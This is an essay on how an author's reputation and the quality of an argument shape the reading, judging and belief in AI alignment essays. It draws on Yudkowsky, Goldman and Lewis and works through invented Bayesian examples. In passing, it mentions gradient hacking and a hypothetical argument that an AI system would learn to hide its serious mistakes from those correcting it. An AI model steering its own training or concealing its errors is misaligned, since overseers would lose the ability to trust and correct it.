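# Author reputation and argument quality in the uptake of AI alignment writing

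## What it means for an alignment essay to succeed

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. Much of the field's early theory appeared as essays and forum posts, because most academics long regarded the subject as fringe and because researchers who expected AI to advance quickly found journals too slow, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* recounts. Conceptual work also fits poorly at machine learning conferences because it rarely improves a benchmark score. Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay founded the Alignment Journal in 2026 partly to publish such work.

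A few texts have had a disproportionate influence on how alignment researchers think. In a 2003 paper, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the paperclip maximiser, an imagined machine that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else. In the 2008 series of blog posts now called the FOOM debate, Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the economist Robin Hanson argued over whether an AI could improve itself so abruptly that one small team would far surpass the rest of the world. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) developed arguments that Yudkowsky had made earlier. Evan Hubinger's post *Gradient hacking* (2019) named the possibility that a model might steer its own training. Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" (2022) treated it as nearly certain that misaligned AI would destroy humanity. Researchers still cite such posts as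 literature. The references of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), for example, include *Gradient hacking* alongside company research blogs and a 1962 RAND memorandum.

Three websites carried much of this writing. LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that Hanson and Yudkowsky started in November 2006. According to the EA Forum's entry on LessWrong's history, Yudkowsky founded the site in March 2009 and seeded it with his earlier posts, arranged into "sequences" to be read in order. The AI Alignment Forum is a more selective site for technical work. According to the EA Forum's entry *AI Alignment Forum*, it opened on 29 October 2018 and replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from about 2015. Habryka (2018) wrote in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* that a core goal was to make it easier for new people to start technical alignment research.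 The forum opened with between 50 and 100 members, and everything they post there also appears on LessWrong. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and counts AI among its main concerns.

Scholars who study AI safety from outside take its web forums seriously as places where the field produces knowledge. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) examines four core sites of the community's intellectual life, listing web forums and career advising together as the first.

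Opinions differ on whether forums are a good place to publish alignment research. David Krueger, an academic AI researcher, urged people outside universities to write proper papers. *Publish or perish* (Krueger, 2023) lists the replies he received: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy. One commenter, who had moved from neuroscience to LessWrong, thought the forum far better than a journal because criticism is public and immediate. However, the Alignment Journal, in setting out its plans, describes forum feedback as very uneven, with deep expert review often missing for all but the most popular work.

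### Reading, judging and believing

An alignment essay can succeed in several ways. Its uptake, meaning everything that happens to it after publication, has three stages. First, some people read it. These readers then judge how well its reasons and evidence support its conclusion, and they may show their verdict by voting, commenting or citing it. Finally, some of them change what they believe.

People can stop partway through these stages or skip some of them. A researcher can use the term "gradient hacking" for years while thinking it is unlikely to happen, or admire an essay without changing their estimate of the risk. Someone who hears that a famous researcher expects catastrophe may become more worried without having read any of the researcher's posts.

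An author's name could make a difference at any of these points. Suppose someone posts an essay arguing that an AI system trained to report its own mistakes will learn to hide the serious ones, because serious mistakes lead to more retraining. The fourth of the argument's five steps assumes, without evidence, that the system can tell a serious mistake from a trivial one. The same essay could appear under the name of a researcher whom most of the forum's users know, or under the name of somebody who registered last week.

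Well-known authors already have readers, because some people follow their posts and others click when they recognise the name. Newcomers have to get past a moderator first. On LessWrong, moderators check every first contribution by hand, according to *From paperclips to bombs*, an account of how debate about AI risk evolved. On the EA Forum, they often move a first post to the writer's "personal blog", which keeps it off the front page by default, according to the forum's *New start here*. Votes then affect how many people see a post, and established users' votes count for more. Outside the forums, readers can dismiss a post because they don't know the author's name. A commenter on Krueger's post had shown LessWrong articles to people in machine learning, and one response was that they had "never heard of the author" and assumed there was a reason for that.

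If a reader recognizes the author's name, they may suppose that the author has an answer to the gap in the fourth step and left it out to save space. If the name is unfamiliar, the same gap looks like something the author failed to notice. Neither guess is foolish, but they lead to different judgments of the same text.

A reader who cannot tell whether a step in an essay's argument holds must still decide how much to believe the conclusion. They may find it more credible just because the author has studied the subject for fifteen years and believes it, but few readers would do the same for an author who created an account last week. Adopting a belief because someone else holds it, without checking the reasons, is called deference.

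Some made-up figures show how these effects combine.

| | Well-known author | Newcomer | Advantage of the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who read the post | 3,000 | 300 | 10 times |
| Readers who judge it sound | 1,200 (40%) | 90 (30%) | 1.33 times |
| Of those, people who change their minds | 240 (20%) | 9 (10%) | 2 times |

The advantages multiply, so the well-known author changes about 27 times as many minds with the same essay. Most of that gap opens before anyone starts reading, so someone who saw only the bottom row might wrongly conclude that readers find this author far more persuasive. With other numbers, the gap could come mainly from the last row, which would be a different problem. Changing how a site ranks posts might narrow a gap in reading, but it would do little about readers who believe a conclusion because of who reached it.

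Argument quality can also help an essay at every stage. Readers recommend a strong post to others, its argument survives scrutiny, and it gives people a reason to change their minds. The example holds quality constant, but real essays by different authors differ in both reputation and quality, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

### Three things people call reputation

Reputation here means what readers believe about an author before they start reading. That belief can rest on a record of being right, on fame, or on institutional rank. These are worth distinguishing because they give readers quite different amounts of information about whether the next essay is correct.

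The most useful kind of reputation is a record of being right, which consists of past claims that somebody has since been able to check. Such a record has been hard to establish in alignment because so many of the early essays were about machines that nobody had built.

Fame is how many people know a writer's name. It often follows from good work, but it can also follow from being early, writing well or holding alarming views. On one reading of his career, Yudkowsky is the obvious example of someone whose fame and track record don't match. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, grants that Yudkowsky has probably spent more time thinking about AI risk than anyone else, and that he and Bostrom did the most to develop and popularise the concern. Garfinkel still calls Yudkowsky's record as a technological forecaster "at best fairly mixed", but admits to picking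 the examples because they were bad. A reader can dispute that assessment and still accept that fame and track record are different things.

Institutional rank comes from posts, prizes and memberships. It is imperfect evidence of ability because it moves in jumps, while ability varies smoothly. *Matthew* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2012) uses an example from the sociologist Robert Merton. The French Academy has only forty seats, so the forty-first most deserving person goes without the title, however small the difference in talent. People also gain rank by association, since others often judge a new PhD by the prestige of the supervisor or university. Another form of rank is membership of the Alignment Forum, which requires "significant trust" from existing members. According to Transformer, the forum's moderators do not consider a job in alignment sufficient.

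A researcher's standing in one subject may not carry over to another. Jacob Tsimerman, one of the advisers the Alignment Journal announced in 2026, won that year's Fields Medal for work in arithmetic geometry. The medal is very strong evidence that Tsimerman can tell a valid proof from an invalid one. It is weaker evidence of good judgment about how advanced AI will behave, although Tsimerman has recently worked on that too. The journal's biographies now present academic and forum standing together, with links to both a Google Scholar page and a LessWrong profile for several board members.

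### Why influence does not reveal its cause

Many of the most influential alignment essays came from a few well-known people. This doesn't show that the essays became influential because of who wrote them, since good arguments also build reputations.

A small group of famous authors could top a forum's list of influential posts whether its readers respond to merit or to reputation. Imagine a forum where readers ignore bylines completely. A few writers are much better than the rest, their posts spread on merit, and after some years everybody knows who they are. The same list could also emerge on a forum where readers look at little except bylines. Several writers of ordinary ability become known through early luck, and from then on whatever they post does well.

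Sociologists of science have struggled for decades to separate the effects of status from those of quality. Merton called one part of this problem the Matthew effect: already recognised scientists tend to receive more credit than others for comparable work. It is difficult to establish that the work is comparable. Azoulay and colleagues note that status may itself affect outcomes or may simply be a by-product of quality, and that in many settings the causation is as likely to run one way as the other. MIT News' *How the Matthew Effect helps some scientific papers gain popularity* likewise describes the effect as hard to identify in citations.

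Merton also observed that recognition brings resources, which improve the work. A prominent scientist gets better students and facilities, and a prominent alignment writer presumably gets sharper comments on drafts, more capable colleagues and easier funding. The writer's next essay may then be better than it would otherwise have been. If so, reputation caused the essay's success by improving its argument, and readers were not mistaken to approve of it.

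The effects of reputation and argument quality are hard to separate in alignment for two reasons. First, the obvious measures of an essay's quality, such as scores, citations and the adoption of its terms, are all forms of uptake, so using them to show that an essay succeeded on merit is circular. If expert scrutiny goes mainly to the most popular posts, well-known authors are also more likely to have their errors found and their arguments repaired. Second, according to theories of status, people rely on social cues when they cannot assess quality directly, and the Alignment Journal itself describes foundational alignment work as often difficult to evaluate. This gives some reason to expect names to matter more in alignment than in a field where a referee can check the proof, but whether they do, and by how much, would have to be measured.

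Separating the effects of author reputation and argument quality requires a case where one changes and the other doesn't. For example, the same text might appear under different names, an author's reputation might change after the text is finished, or an idea might spread among people who don't know who thought of it.

### Three views of the author's name

Three positions on how much a name ought to count, and how much it has counted, recur in the field's own writing.

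- Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, holds that a reader who fully knows and understands an argument has very little left to learn from the standing of the person who made it.
- Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, holds that people should let the views of their peers and of experts dominate their beliefs and give their own impression no more weight than one peer's, which makes a name that signals expertise fair evidence.
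- Garfinkel holds that excessive deference to a few highly visible thinkers, to which newcomers may be especially prone, may be making people more frightened of AI than they need to be.

*Big Picture AI Safety*, which draws on 17 interviews with experts in 2023 and 2024, also reports the last of these worries, listing too little independent thought among the mistakes the experts most commonly saw in the field.

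Nobody can read everything, and all three views allow readers to use an author's name to decide what to read. Yudkowsky's claim applies only once the reader has the whole argument and the skill to follow it. Garfinkel calls some deference reasonable, especially for people who have not yet studied the subject. Yudkowsky and Lewis disagree about how much the author's identity should matter after a reader has finished an essay and judged its argument. Yudkowsky thinks it should change that judgment very little, while Lewis treats the judgment as one piece of fallible evidence, which the beliefs of people better placed to judge should usually outweigh.

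## The view that arguments should replace the author's authority

Yudkowsky published *Argument Screens Off Authority* on the Overcoming Bias blog in December 2007. Its examples come from geology, physics and a garden sprinkler, and it does not discuss AI. But LessWrong users have linked to it in arguments about AI, including a 2022 discussion of how to respond to AI risk, and in other debates as recently as December 2024.

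Yudkowsky describes two cases in which a good reputation and a good argument at first seem to count equally. In the first, Barry, a famous geologist, makes a surprising claim about rocks without giving any argument, and a listener called Arthur thinks it 90% likely to be true. Charles, a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record, makes an equally surprising claim about rocks, and Arthur gives it 10%. In the second, David backs a surprising claim about physics with a detailed explanation and references, while Ernie defends an equally surprising claim with several leaps of faith. Arthur again gives the two claims 90% and 10%.

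Arthur then gets the information he lacked about each pair. Barry and Charles write out full technical arguments that are equally good and have correct references. David and Ernie have much the same credentials. Yudkowsky argues that Barry's lead over Charles should now almost vanish, but that David should keep a large lead over Ernie. An argument can therefore replace standing, but not the other way round.

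The scenarios work only if Arthur can follow the technical arguments and David and Ernie have each given the best explanation they could give anyone, so that Ernie isn't holding back a better one. Most objections to the essay are really about how often these conditions are met.

### The chain from truth to expert belief

Probability theory's term for the relation between argument and authority is "screening off." A screens off B from C when, once you know A, learning B tells you nothing more about C. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a sprinkler that makes a sidewalk slippery. The sidewalk is slippery for about nine of every ten minutes the sprinkler runs, so if the sprinkler is on, the chance of a slippery sidewalk is 90%. The sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night, so someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance at 9%. Someone who knows both facts should say 90%, the same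 as if they knew only that the sprinkler was on, because night makes the sidewalk slippery only through the sprinkler.

Yudkowsky puts truth, argument and expert opinion in a chain of the same kind:

truth → quality of the argument → expert belief

True claims tend to have good arguments behind them, and experts who see good arguments tend to accept them (in theory, as Yudkowsky adds). A reader who hears that an expert believes something can work backwards. There is probably a good argument for it, and so it is probably true. A reader who already has the argument in hand doesn't need to make that inference. In symbols:

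P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

### A worked example

The following example illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose an essay claims that a certain training method will teach AI systems to hide their mistakes. Before reading it, a reader gives the claim a probability of 0.5. The essay's argument will be strong with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. A respected researcher endorses strong arguments with probability 0.9 and weak ones with probability 0.2, and the endorsement depends only on the argument's strength. The researcher could also be the essay's author, since a careful author rarely publishes an argument they think is weak.

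Suppose the reader learns only that the researcher endorses the essay. The chance of an endorsement is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76 if the claim is true, and 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41 if it is false. The reader should therefore raise the probability of the claim from 0.5 to 0.76 / (0.76 + 0.41), or 0.65.

If the reader instead works through the argument and establishes that it is strong, the probability rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or 0.73. Hearing about the endorsement afterwards leaves it at 0.73, because both 0.8 and 0.3 are multiplied by the same 0.9, which cancels out. A reader who treated the argument and the endorsement as independent evidence would count the argument twice and reach 0.83.

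The reader ends up in the same place whether they learn of the endorsement or read the argument first, but only the argument adds information once the other is known. A reader who knows only of the endorsement is at 0.65, and reading the essay will move them up to 0.73 if the argument is strong or down to 0.22 if it is weak. A reader who has already found the argument weak stays at 0.22 however many researchers praise the essay, provided those researchers are responding only to the argument.

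### When the reader can misjudge the argument

So far the reader has been able to tell for certain whether an argument is strong. Suppose instead that they judge both strong and weak arguments correctly 75% of the time. They will judge the argument strong with probability 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65 if the claim is true, and 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.40 if it is false. Judging the argument strong therefore raises their probability that the claim is true only to 0.62.

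The researcher's endorsement now matters again because it is evidence about whether the reader has read the argument correctly. The chance that the reader judges the argument strong and the researcher endorses it is 0.55 if the claim is true and about 0.24 if it is false, so when both happen, the probability that the claim is true is 0.70.

| How often the reader judges arguments correctly | Probability after judging the argument strong | Probability after also hearing the endorsement |
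|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 75% | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 100% | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Authority makes more difference when it conflicts with the reader's own judgment of the argument. A reader with 75% accuracy who finds the argument weak should lower their probability that the claim is true to 0.37, but an endorsement brings it back up to 0.55, so they go from thinking the claim is probably false to thinking it is slightly more likely true than not. Someone who notices an unsupported step in an essay and then sees a famous name at the top is in roughly this position.

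These figures are based on the assumption that the reader and the researcher make mistakes independently. If both fall for the same persuasive prose, the researcher's endorsement is weaker evidence. People who treat names as fair evidence are mainly concerned with how far an unreliable reader should trust a name.

Yudkowsky accepts that authority never becomes completely irrelevant, so the essay's title is stronger than its conclusion. Good authorities are more likely to know about counterevidence that an argument leaves out. Judging a single step may also require intuitions that a reader could acquire only through the same thirty years of experience. Yudkowsky would give slightly more credence to a statement about Bayesian probability from E. T. Jaynes, a leading authority on it, than to the same statement from Yudkowsky. But this advantage holds only when other things are equal, and a stronger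 argument easily outweighs it. Yudkowsky had found a small error in one of Jaynes's books, for example.

### How often readers know the whole argument

Hanson was among the first to object. In the comments on *Argument Screens Off Authority*, he pointed out that only a few technical fields have both complete technical arguments and a substantial audience able to understand them. Even in those fields, people seldom write these arguments out.

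Other commenters doubted that readers can tell when they have understood an argument. One described opponents of evolution or climate science who learn a slogan, such as "water is the biggest greenhouse gas", and feel entitled to discount people who have studied the subject for years. Another imagined a high school student who checks every step of a proof and finds no error, and a mathematician who then glances at it and calls it invalid. Most people would believe the mathematician, even though the student has the whole argument on the page. The student may be near the top row of the table while believing they are at the bottom.

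A commenter replying to Hanson in the same thread conceded the point but defended the advice as a general policy. The commenter argued that people tend to trust authority too much when they could partly evaluate the arguments, that experts follow one another, and that errors in mathematics go unnoticed. The commenter concluded that it is usually wiser to give the argument more weight than one is inclined to.

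That defence depends on which way people usually err, and the commenters disagreed about this. One saw no overall bias towards or away from authority. Another, writing seventeen years after the original exchange, thought that much of the public now trusts experts too little. Popular cranks tend to explain themselves better than experts do, and their audiences overrate their own understanding. A single flaw can ruin an argument, and a partial check may well miss it. Yudkowsky also offered global warming as an exception. So many observations bear on it that someone who tries to check the evidence alone will do even worse than someone who tries to work out which authority to trust.

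A better reply is that a reader can learn something definite from part of an argument. In the earlier example, a reader who can't assess the whole essay may still see that nothing in it supports the fourth step, whoever wrote it. If the author's name suggests that an answer exists, a reader on a forum can ask for it. If the author replies that there is nothing more, they are in Ernie's position, and their credentials can't support the step.

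Readers who give up on judging arguments have to choose an authority. One commenter admitted to taking the astronomer Carl Sagan seriously and the pope not at all, and wondered when they had decided this. People who accept only authorities who already share their outlook will learn little from them. Another commenter proposed judging authorities by measured competence, such as a surgeon's success rate, rather than by titles and memberships. This is sensible advice for choosing a surgeon, but early alignment authors had little record of this kind.

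### Evidence that experts do not write down

Hanson also observed that the arguments people present are often only a small part of what convinced them. Another comment on the essay made the same point about "Argument Goodness", the middle term in Yudkowsky's diagram. The term covers both the reasons that persuaded the expert and the reasons the expert wrote down, and these always differ somewhat.

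Some of the missing evidence may be impossible to write down. One commenter noted that mathematicians can be quite sure a statement is true long before they can sketch a proof, and thought this sense came from doing mathematics rather than reading about it. A professional clarinettist's judgement of a piece of music might be similar. If experts have such knowledge, their beliefs reflect the truth in ways the published argument doesn't capture, so their opinion is still evidence even for a reader who has understood the argument perfectly.

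To include this in the worked example, suppose the researcher has seen some unpublished experiments. When the argument is strong, they now endorse it 95% of the time if the claim is true and 75% of the time if it is false. A reader who is certain that the argument is strong should raise their probability for the claim from 0.73 to 0.77 on hearing of the endorsement. This change is small, but it would be larger if the researcher had more relevant evidence that the reader lacked.

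How much this matters in alignment probably depends on the author. An engineer at an AI company may have seen results that the company won't release. Someone writing about advanced AI in 2008 had fewer observations to withhold, but might have remembered many failed ideas they never wrote about.

One reply to the example from mathematics was that outsiders can check a proof much more easily than other kinds of argument, and that most of the value of mathematics lies in statements that already have proofs. This reply hardly applies to alignment essays, which rarely contain proofs. A more general reply is that readers trust an expert's unwritten reasons partly because they expect the expert to reason well, and a published argument is a sample of that reasoning. If the sample is bad, readers should think less of the reasons they cannot see. A respected author therefore deserves some credit for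 unwritten evidence when an essay is sound but incomplete, and much less when it contains an obvious mistake.

A sound argument can also leave the overall question largely unresolved. One commenter compared everyday arguments to single terms in a very large sum. If a speaker chose a term because it favoured their side, learning its value tells you little about the total. For example, an essay might correctly describe every step of one way AI could cause a catastrophe without showing that catastrophe is likely. An expert's overall estimate might reflect considerations that the essay leaves out. Readers can look for those considerations themselves, starting with the essay's critics, but this is slow, and few people will finish on a subject as broad as AI risk. The objection therefore still largely applies to anyone trying to estimate the total risk.

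### Why the asymmetry needs a defence

One commenter liked the conclusion but thought Yudkowsky had assumed it. They said the same passage, with a few words rearranged, would show that authority screens off evidence. They claimed that medieval scholars had thought much this way, using authority to decide what counted as evidence. A later commenter called this a caricature and listed medieval critics of Aristotle.

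The best defence of this view compares the effect of changing the arguments with the effect of changing the experts' status. If somebody finds a decisive argument, experts change their minds, but giving a theory's supporters grander university titles doesn't make the theory truer or its arguments better. A reply in the thread made the same point from observation, saying that evidence often changes what experts believe, but never the other way round. A famous name can make an argument look stronger to a reader without improving the argument.

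This defence establishes the direction of the arrows, but the asymmetry also depends on experts making mistakes. If the researcher in the worked example endorsed every strong argument and no weak ones, hearing of an endorsement would take the reader to 0.73, just as learning that the argument was strong would, and reading the essay would add nothing. So the case for reading the argument gets weaker as experts get more reliable.

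Some philosophers have defended something close to the reverse of Yudkowsky's view. Linda Zagzebski proposed that someone who learns what an authority believes should adopt that belief, and should let the authority's belief replace all their own earlier reasons. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) rejects this "Preemption Thesis" because of its problematic results. Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority*, defend a limited version. They argue that a layperson who learns what an authority thinks usually has reason to believe that the authority has evaluated the layperson's own evidence better, and should therefore stop relying directly on that evidence.

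In the worked example, a reader with 75% accuracy who followed this advice would go to 0.65 on hearing the endorsement and stay there. Their own reading would have taken them to 0.70 if they found the argument strong or 0.55 if they found it weak. If their mistakes are independent of the researcher's, they lose information by ignoring that reading. Constantin and Grundmann would be right in a case where the researcher had already noticed and correctly weighed everything the reader noticed. That is plausible when a patient questions a doctor's reading of an ordinary X-ray, but less plausible for a speculative essay with a gap in its fourth step, which the author may have missed.

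### A rule for readers

Yudkowsky's essay is about how Arthur *should* reason. It contains no data on whether real readers still trust Barry more than Charles after reading equally good cases from both. Testing this requires experiments that show people the same text under different names.

How to interpret such experiments depends on how well readers judge arguments. Someone who reasons exactly as the worked example requires, but judges arguments correctly only three times in four, will give a claim a probability of 0.70 when they know a respected researcher wrote the essay and 0.62 when they know nothing about the author. Neither answer is a mistake, even though the text is the same. A difference of that size among readers who find the subject hard would be compatible with Yudkowsky's view. The same difference among specialists who had checked every step, and had no reason to think the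 author knew anything more, would mean they were giving the author's name too much weight.

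## The view that an author's name is fair evidence

A reader who sometimes misjudges arguments has some reason to consider who wrote an essay. Nobody can read everything, and many readers can't check technical claims. But they can often find out whether an author's earlier work was good, and people who have written well before tend to do so again.

Suppose a reader scores essays from 0 to 10 for the quality of their arguments. One author's essays average 7 and another's average 4. Each author's scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, so about two-thirds of them fall within 1.5 points of that author's average. If both authors publish an essay today and the reader has time for only one, the first author's will score higher about 92% of the time. People disagree about whether the authors' names should still count as evidence once the reader has finished both essays.

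### Combining the name with the text

A reader's score for an essay is a measurement, and measurements have errors. Let m be the average quality of an author's texts and t² their variance (the square of the standard deviation). Let s be the score the reader gives this text, and e² the variance of the reader's errors. The best estimate of the text's quality is then

(e²m + t²s) / (e² + t²)

When the uncertainty in both the author's record and the reader's own score follows a bell curve, the standard Bayesian estimate of an argument's quality is a weighted average of the two. The score gets more weight when the author's work is uneven, and the record gets more weight when the reader is error-prone.

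Suppose the reader skims both essays, so e = 2, and each seems to be a 6. The estimate is (4 × 7 + 2.25 × 6) / 6.25, or 6.6, for the author who averages 7, and 4.7 for the author who averages 4.

| Typical reading error (e) | Author averaging 7 | Author averaging 4 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (quick reading) | 6.6 | 4.7 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 5.4 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 (careful reading) | 6.1 | 5.8 | 0.3 |

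A reader who rates an essay a 6 may be underrating a 7 or overrating a 5. The author's past work is evidence about which mistake is more likely. An unprejudiced reader who wants only to be accurate will therefore rate the same text differently depending on who wrote it.

The difference in ratings should shrink as the reader takes more care. The name gets 64% of the weight in a quick reading, 10% in a careful one, and none in a reading without error. The last case is Yudkowsky's claim that argument screens off authority. A reader who spends a week checking every step and still rates the well-known author's essay two points higher can't justify the gap by treating the name as evidence.

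### How a novice can estimate an author's quality

The calculation is only as accurate as the reader's estimate of m, which a novice may not know how to make. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how someone with no usable opinion on a subject could justifiably trust one of two experts who disagree about it. He listed five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree, third parties' appraisals of the experts (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

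Novices can use experts' arguments to judge the experts even when they can't follow the arguments. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if its truth is out of the novice's reach, and most steps in an expert's argument are esoteric. But a novice can still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other never does, which is some evidence that the first knows more. On a forum, a reader can look for this pattern in the comments under a post. Goldman warns against relying on quick, smooth replies, because practised debaters give those whether or not they know the subject.

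Counting the experts on each side is less informative than it seems. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, knowing that a thousand of them agree adds nothing to knowing what the guru thinks. Goldman shows that this holds even for followers who agree only some of the time. A second person's agreement adds evidence only if that person is more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false.

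In the earlier example, a respected researcher's endorsement raised a reader's probability for an essay's claim from 0.5 to 0.65. Suppose a second researcher, equally reliable, judges the same argument separately and also endorses it. The chance that both endorse it is 0.8 × 0.9² + 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.66 if the claim is true and 0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.2² = 0.27 if it is false, so the probability rises to 0.71. More such endorsements could never raise it past 0.73, because they show only that the argument is strong. If the second researcher instead repeats the first one's endorsement 80% of the time, whether or not the claim is true, the probability stays at 0.65.

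A novice can often discover an expert's interests more easily than their competence. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A reader of alignment essays could similarly ask whether financial interests have biased an author whose employer sells AI systems, or whose organisation raises money by warning about them. Biases shared by a whole research community are harder to spot, because the other experts a novice might consult have them too.

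Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of all. Novices can use them even if they can't judge an expert's claims when they are made, because claims can become easier to check with time. Few people in 2000 could have worked out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to check by looking up. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something that other people don't. That person's judgment then becomes a reason to trust the people they train or recommend.

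Most of alignment authors' claims about how advanced AI would behave were esoteric in this sense when made. Some can now be checked because capable systems exist, so a reader today can estimate m for an early author better than a reader in 2008 could. However, a forecast is weak evidence about its author unless it was specific enough to be proved wrong.

### Fame, other subjects and newcomers

Readers who have no track record by which to judge an author may use fame instead. Goldman distinguishes actual experts from "reputational" experts, whom others widely believe to be experts whether or not they are. Suppose an author's fame leads a reader to expect essays averaging 7 when they really average 5. If an essay seems like a 6 on a quick reading, the reader will rate it 6.6, whereas the correct expectation would lead to a rating of 5.4. A careful reading reduces the error from 1.2 points to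 0.2.

The estimate can also be based on work in the wrong subject, as it might be for a Fields Medal winner who writes about AI. The record in mathematics is still useful evidence, since careful reasoning probably carries over to some extent. A reader might reasonably start from the average quality of work by people new to alignment and move part of the way towards the author's average in their own field. The reader has to guess how far to move, and a famous prize makes it tempting to move too far.

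The formula can give absurd results for newcomers, who have no record, if readers apply it carelessly. Suppose newcomers' essays average 4, and one newcomer posts an essay that reads as a 9. A reader who plugs in the same figures as before will rate it 5.8, but will give 6.3 to an essay by the well-known author that reads as only a 5.

Newcomers average 4 as a group, but some are much better than that, so it is a mistake to treat an unknown author as one known to be mediocre. If newcomers' individual averages have a standard deviation of 2, the variance for an essay by an unknown newcomer is 1.5² + 2², or 6.25, instead of 2.25. The estimate for the newcomer's essay that reads as a 9 then rises to 7.0, above the estimate for the well-known author's essay. Readers who use names properly should therefore let the text change their estimate more when the author is a newcomer than when the author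 is established.

This helps only if somebody reads the newcomer's essay. If everyone chooses what to read by name, unknown authors can't build a record, and readers never find out that their estimates were wrong. Recommendations partly solve this, since one established researcher who reads widely can vouch for a newcomer to many people who don't.

A more radical objection is that expert status is weak evidence of being right. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that expert judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgments, or even than chance, and that experts have much the same cognitive biases as novices. If this applied fully to alignment, well-known and unknown authors would produce arguments of similar quality on average, and names would hardly matter. The objection applies better to forecasts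 of whether and when catastrophe will happen than to spotting a flaw in a technical argument, which researchers practise and colleagues can correct. An author's name may therefore be good evidence that an essay's reasoning is competent but poor evidence that its probability of disaster is right.

### Arguments that a reader cannot refute

Readers often feel obliged to accept an argument if they can't find anything wrong with it. Slate Star Codex's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, which the blogger Scott Alexander first published in January 2013, defends people who refuse to do so. When he was young, Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes, then the rebuttals, then the rebuttals to those rebuttals. Each seemed obviously correct when he read it.

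Alexander read other cranks, whose theories were just as convincing but contradicted one another, so most had to be false. He concluded that his own sense of what was convincing was worthless in ancient history, and decided to believe the archaeology professors. If false arguments convince a reader as often as true ones do, being convinced is no evidence, and the reader should keep whatever probability they started with. In the formula, such a reader's e is so large that only m is left.

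Most readers can spot some unsound arguments, but failing to find a flaw in an argument is still weak evidence that it is sound. Suppose a reader finds no flaw in 95% of sound arguments and 80% of unsound ones. If they initially give a strange claim a 10% chance of being true, finding no flaw in an argument for it should raise that to only about 12%. Finding a flaw would be much stronger evidence.

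Alexander reserves this attitude for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and trusts his own reasoning in most other cases. He thinks people who never learn this helplessness are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but that only they can discover that something everybody takes for granted is wrong.

Treating an author's name as evidence can work against writers whom alignment researchers now admire. In 2008 these writers had little standing outside a small group of readers, and a reader who sided with most professors would have dismissed the early alignment essays as fringe.

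### Lewis's case for modesty

Alexander defers on a subject where he knows his judgment is bad. Lewis thinks people should defer even when they have no particular reason to distrust themselves. He imagines Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees and have told each other everything they know about one tree. Adam still thinks there is an 80% chance it is an oak, and Beatrice thinks 40%. An outsider who knows nothing about trees has no reason to favour either of them and should say 60%.

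Lewis argues that Adam and Beatrice should say 60% too. Adam may find the shape of the leaves compelling and not see why Beatrice doesn't, but she is equally puzzled by him, and either could be missing something. If Adam gives his own view extra weight because of the leaves, he counts them twice, since they are already part of why he said 80%.

Averaging guesses helps more as the number of people grows. If their errors are independent, the average of 100 guesses typically has one-tenth the error of a single guess. Lewis compares the reader's brain to a sundial and experts' brains to an atomic clock, and someone who can see the clock doesn't need the sundial.

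Lewis describes students who learn in an introductory economics class that a minimum wage must reduce employment, and think this settles the matter. Economists all know the argument and still disagree about minimum wages, so they presumably know other things as well. Similarly, a reader may notice an unsupported step in a famous author's essay. If alignment researchers know about the gap and accept the conclusion anyway, the reader has probably missed something. If the reader thinks nobody has noticed it, Lewis advises publishing the objection and seeing whether the experts change their minds.

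But Lewis defers to the consensus of experts, which gives readers much less reason to trust any single name. If a famous author disagrees with most other experts, readers should give that author's view some extra weight for being good, but they should usually still side with the majority. If the experts are divided, readers should not be confident in any answer. Lewis complains that effective altruists and rationalists (the community around LessWrong) preach independence from outside experts while agreeing almost slavishly with a few "thought leaders" of their own.

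A modest reader may have to use the judgment they are trying to avoid using in order to decide whose consensus counts. Lewis gives the example of someone in the early 1940s who wonders whether a vastly more powerful explosive is possible. Experts on explosives would probably have said no, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. To choose between them, the person has to see that the question is about physics. A reader of early alignment essays had a similar choice between academics who knew how existing AI systems worked and a handful of writers who had thought about far more capable ones.

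Lewis also admits that modesty seems to undermine itself, since most philosophers who study disagreement reject a view as strong as his. He proposes being modest about everything except modesty itself, a solution he calls inelegant. This is a weakness in the theory, but it doesn't show that readers would be more accurate if they ignored other people.

### Yudkowsky's case against modesty

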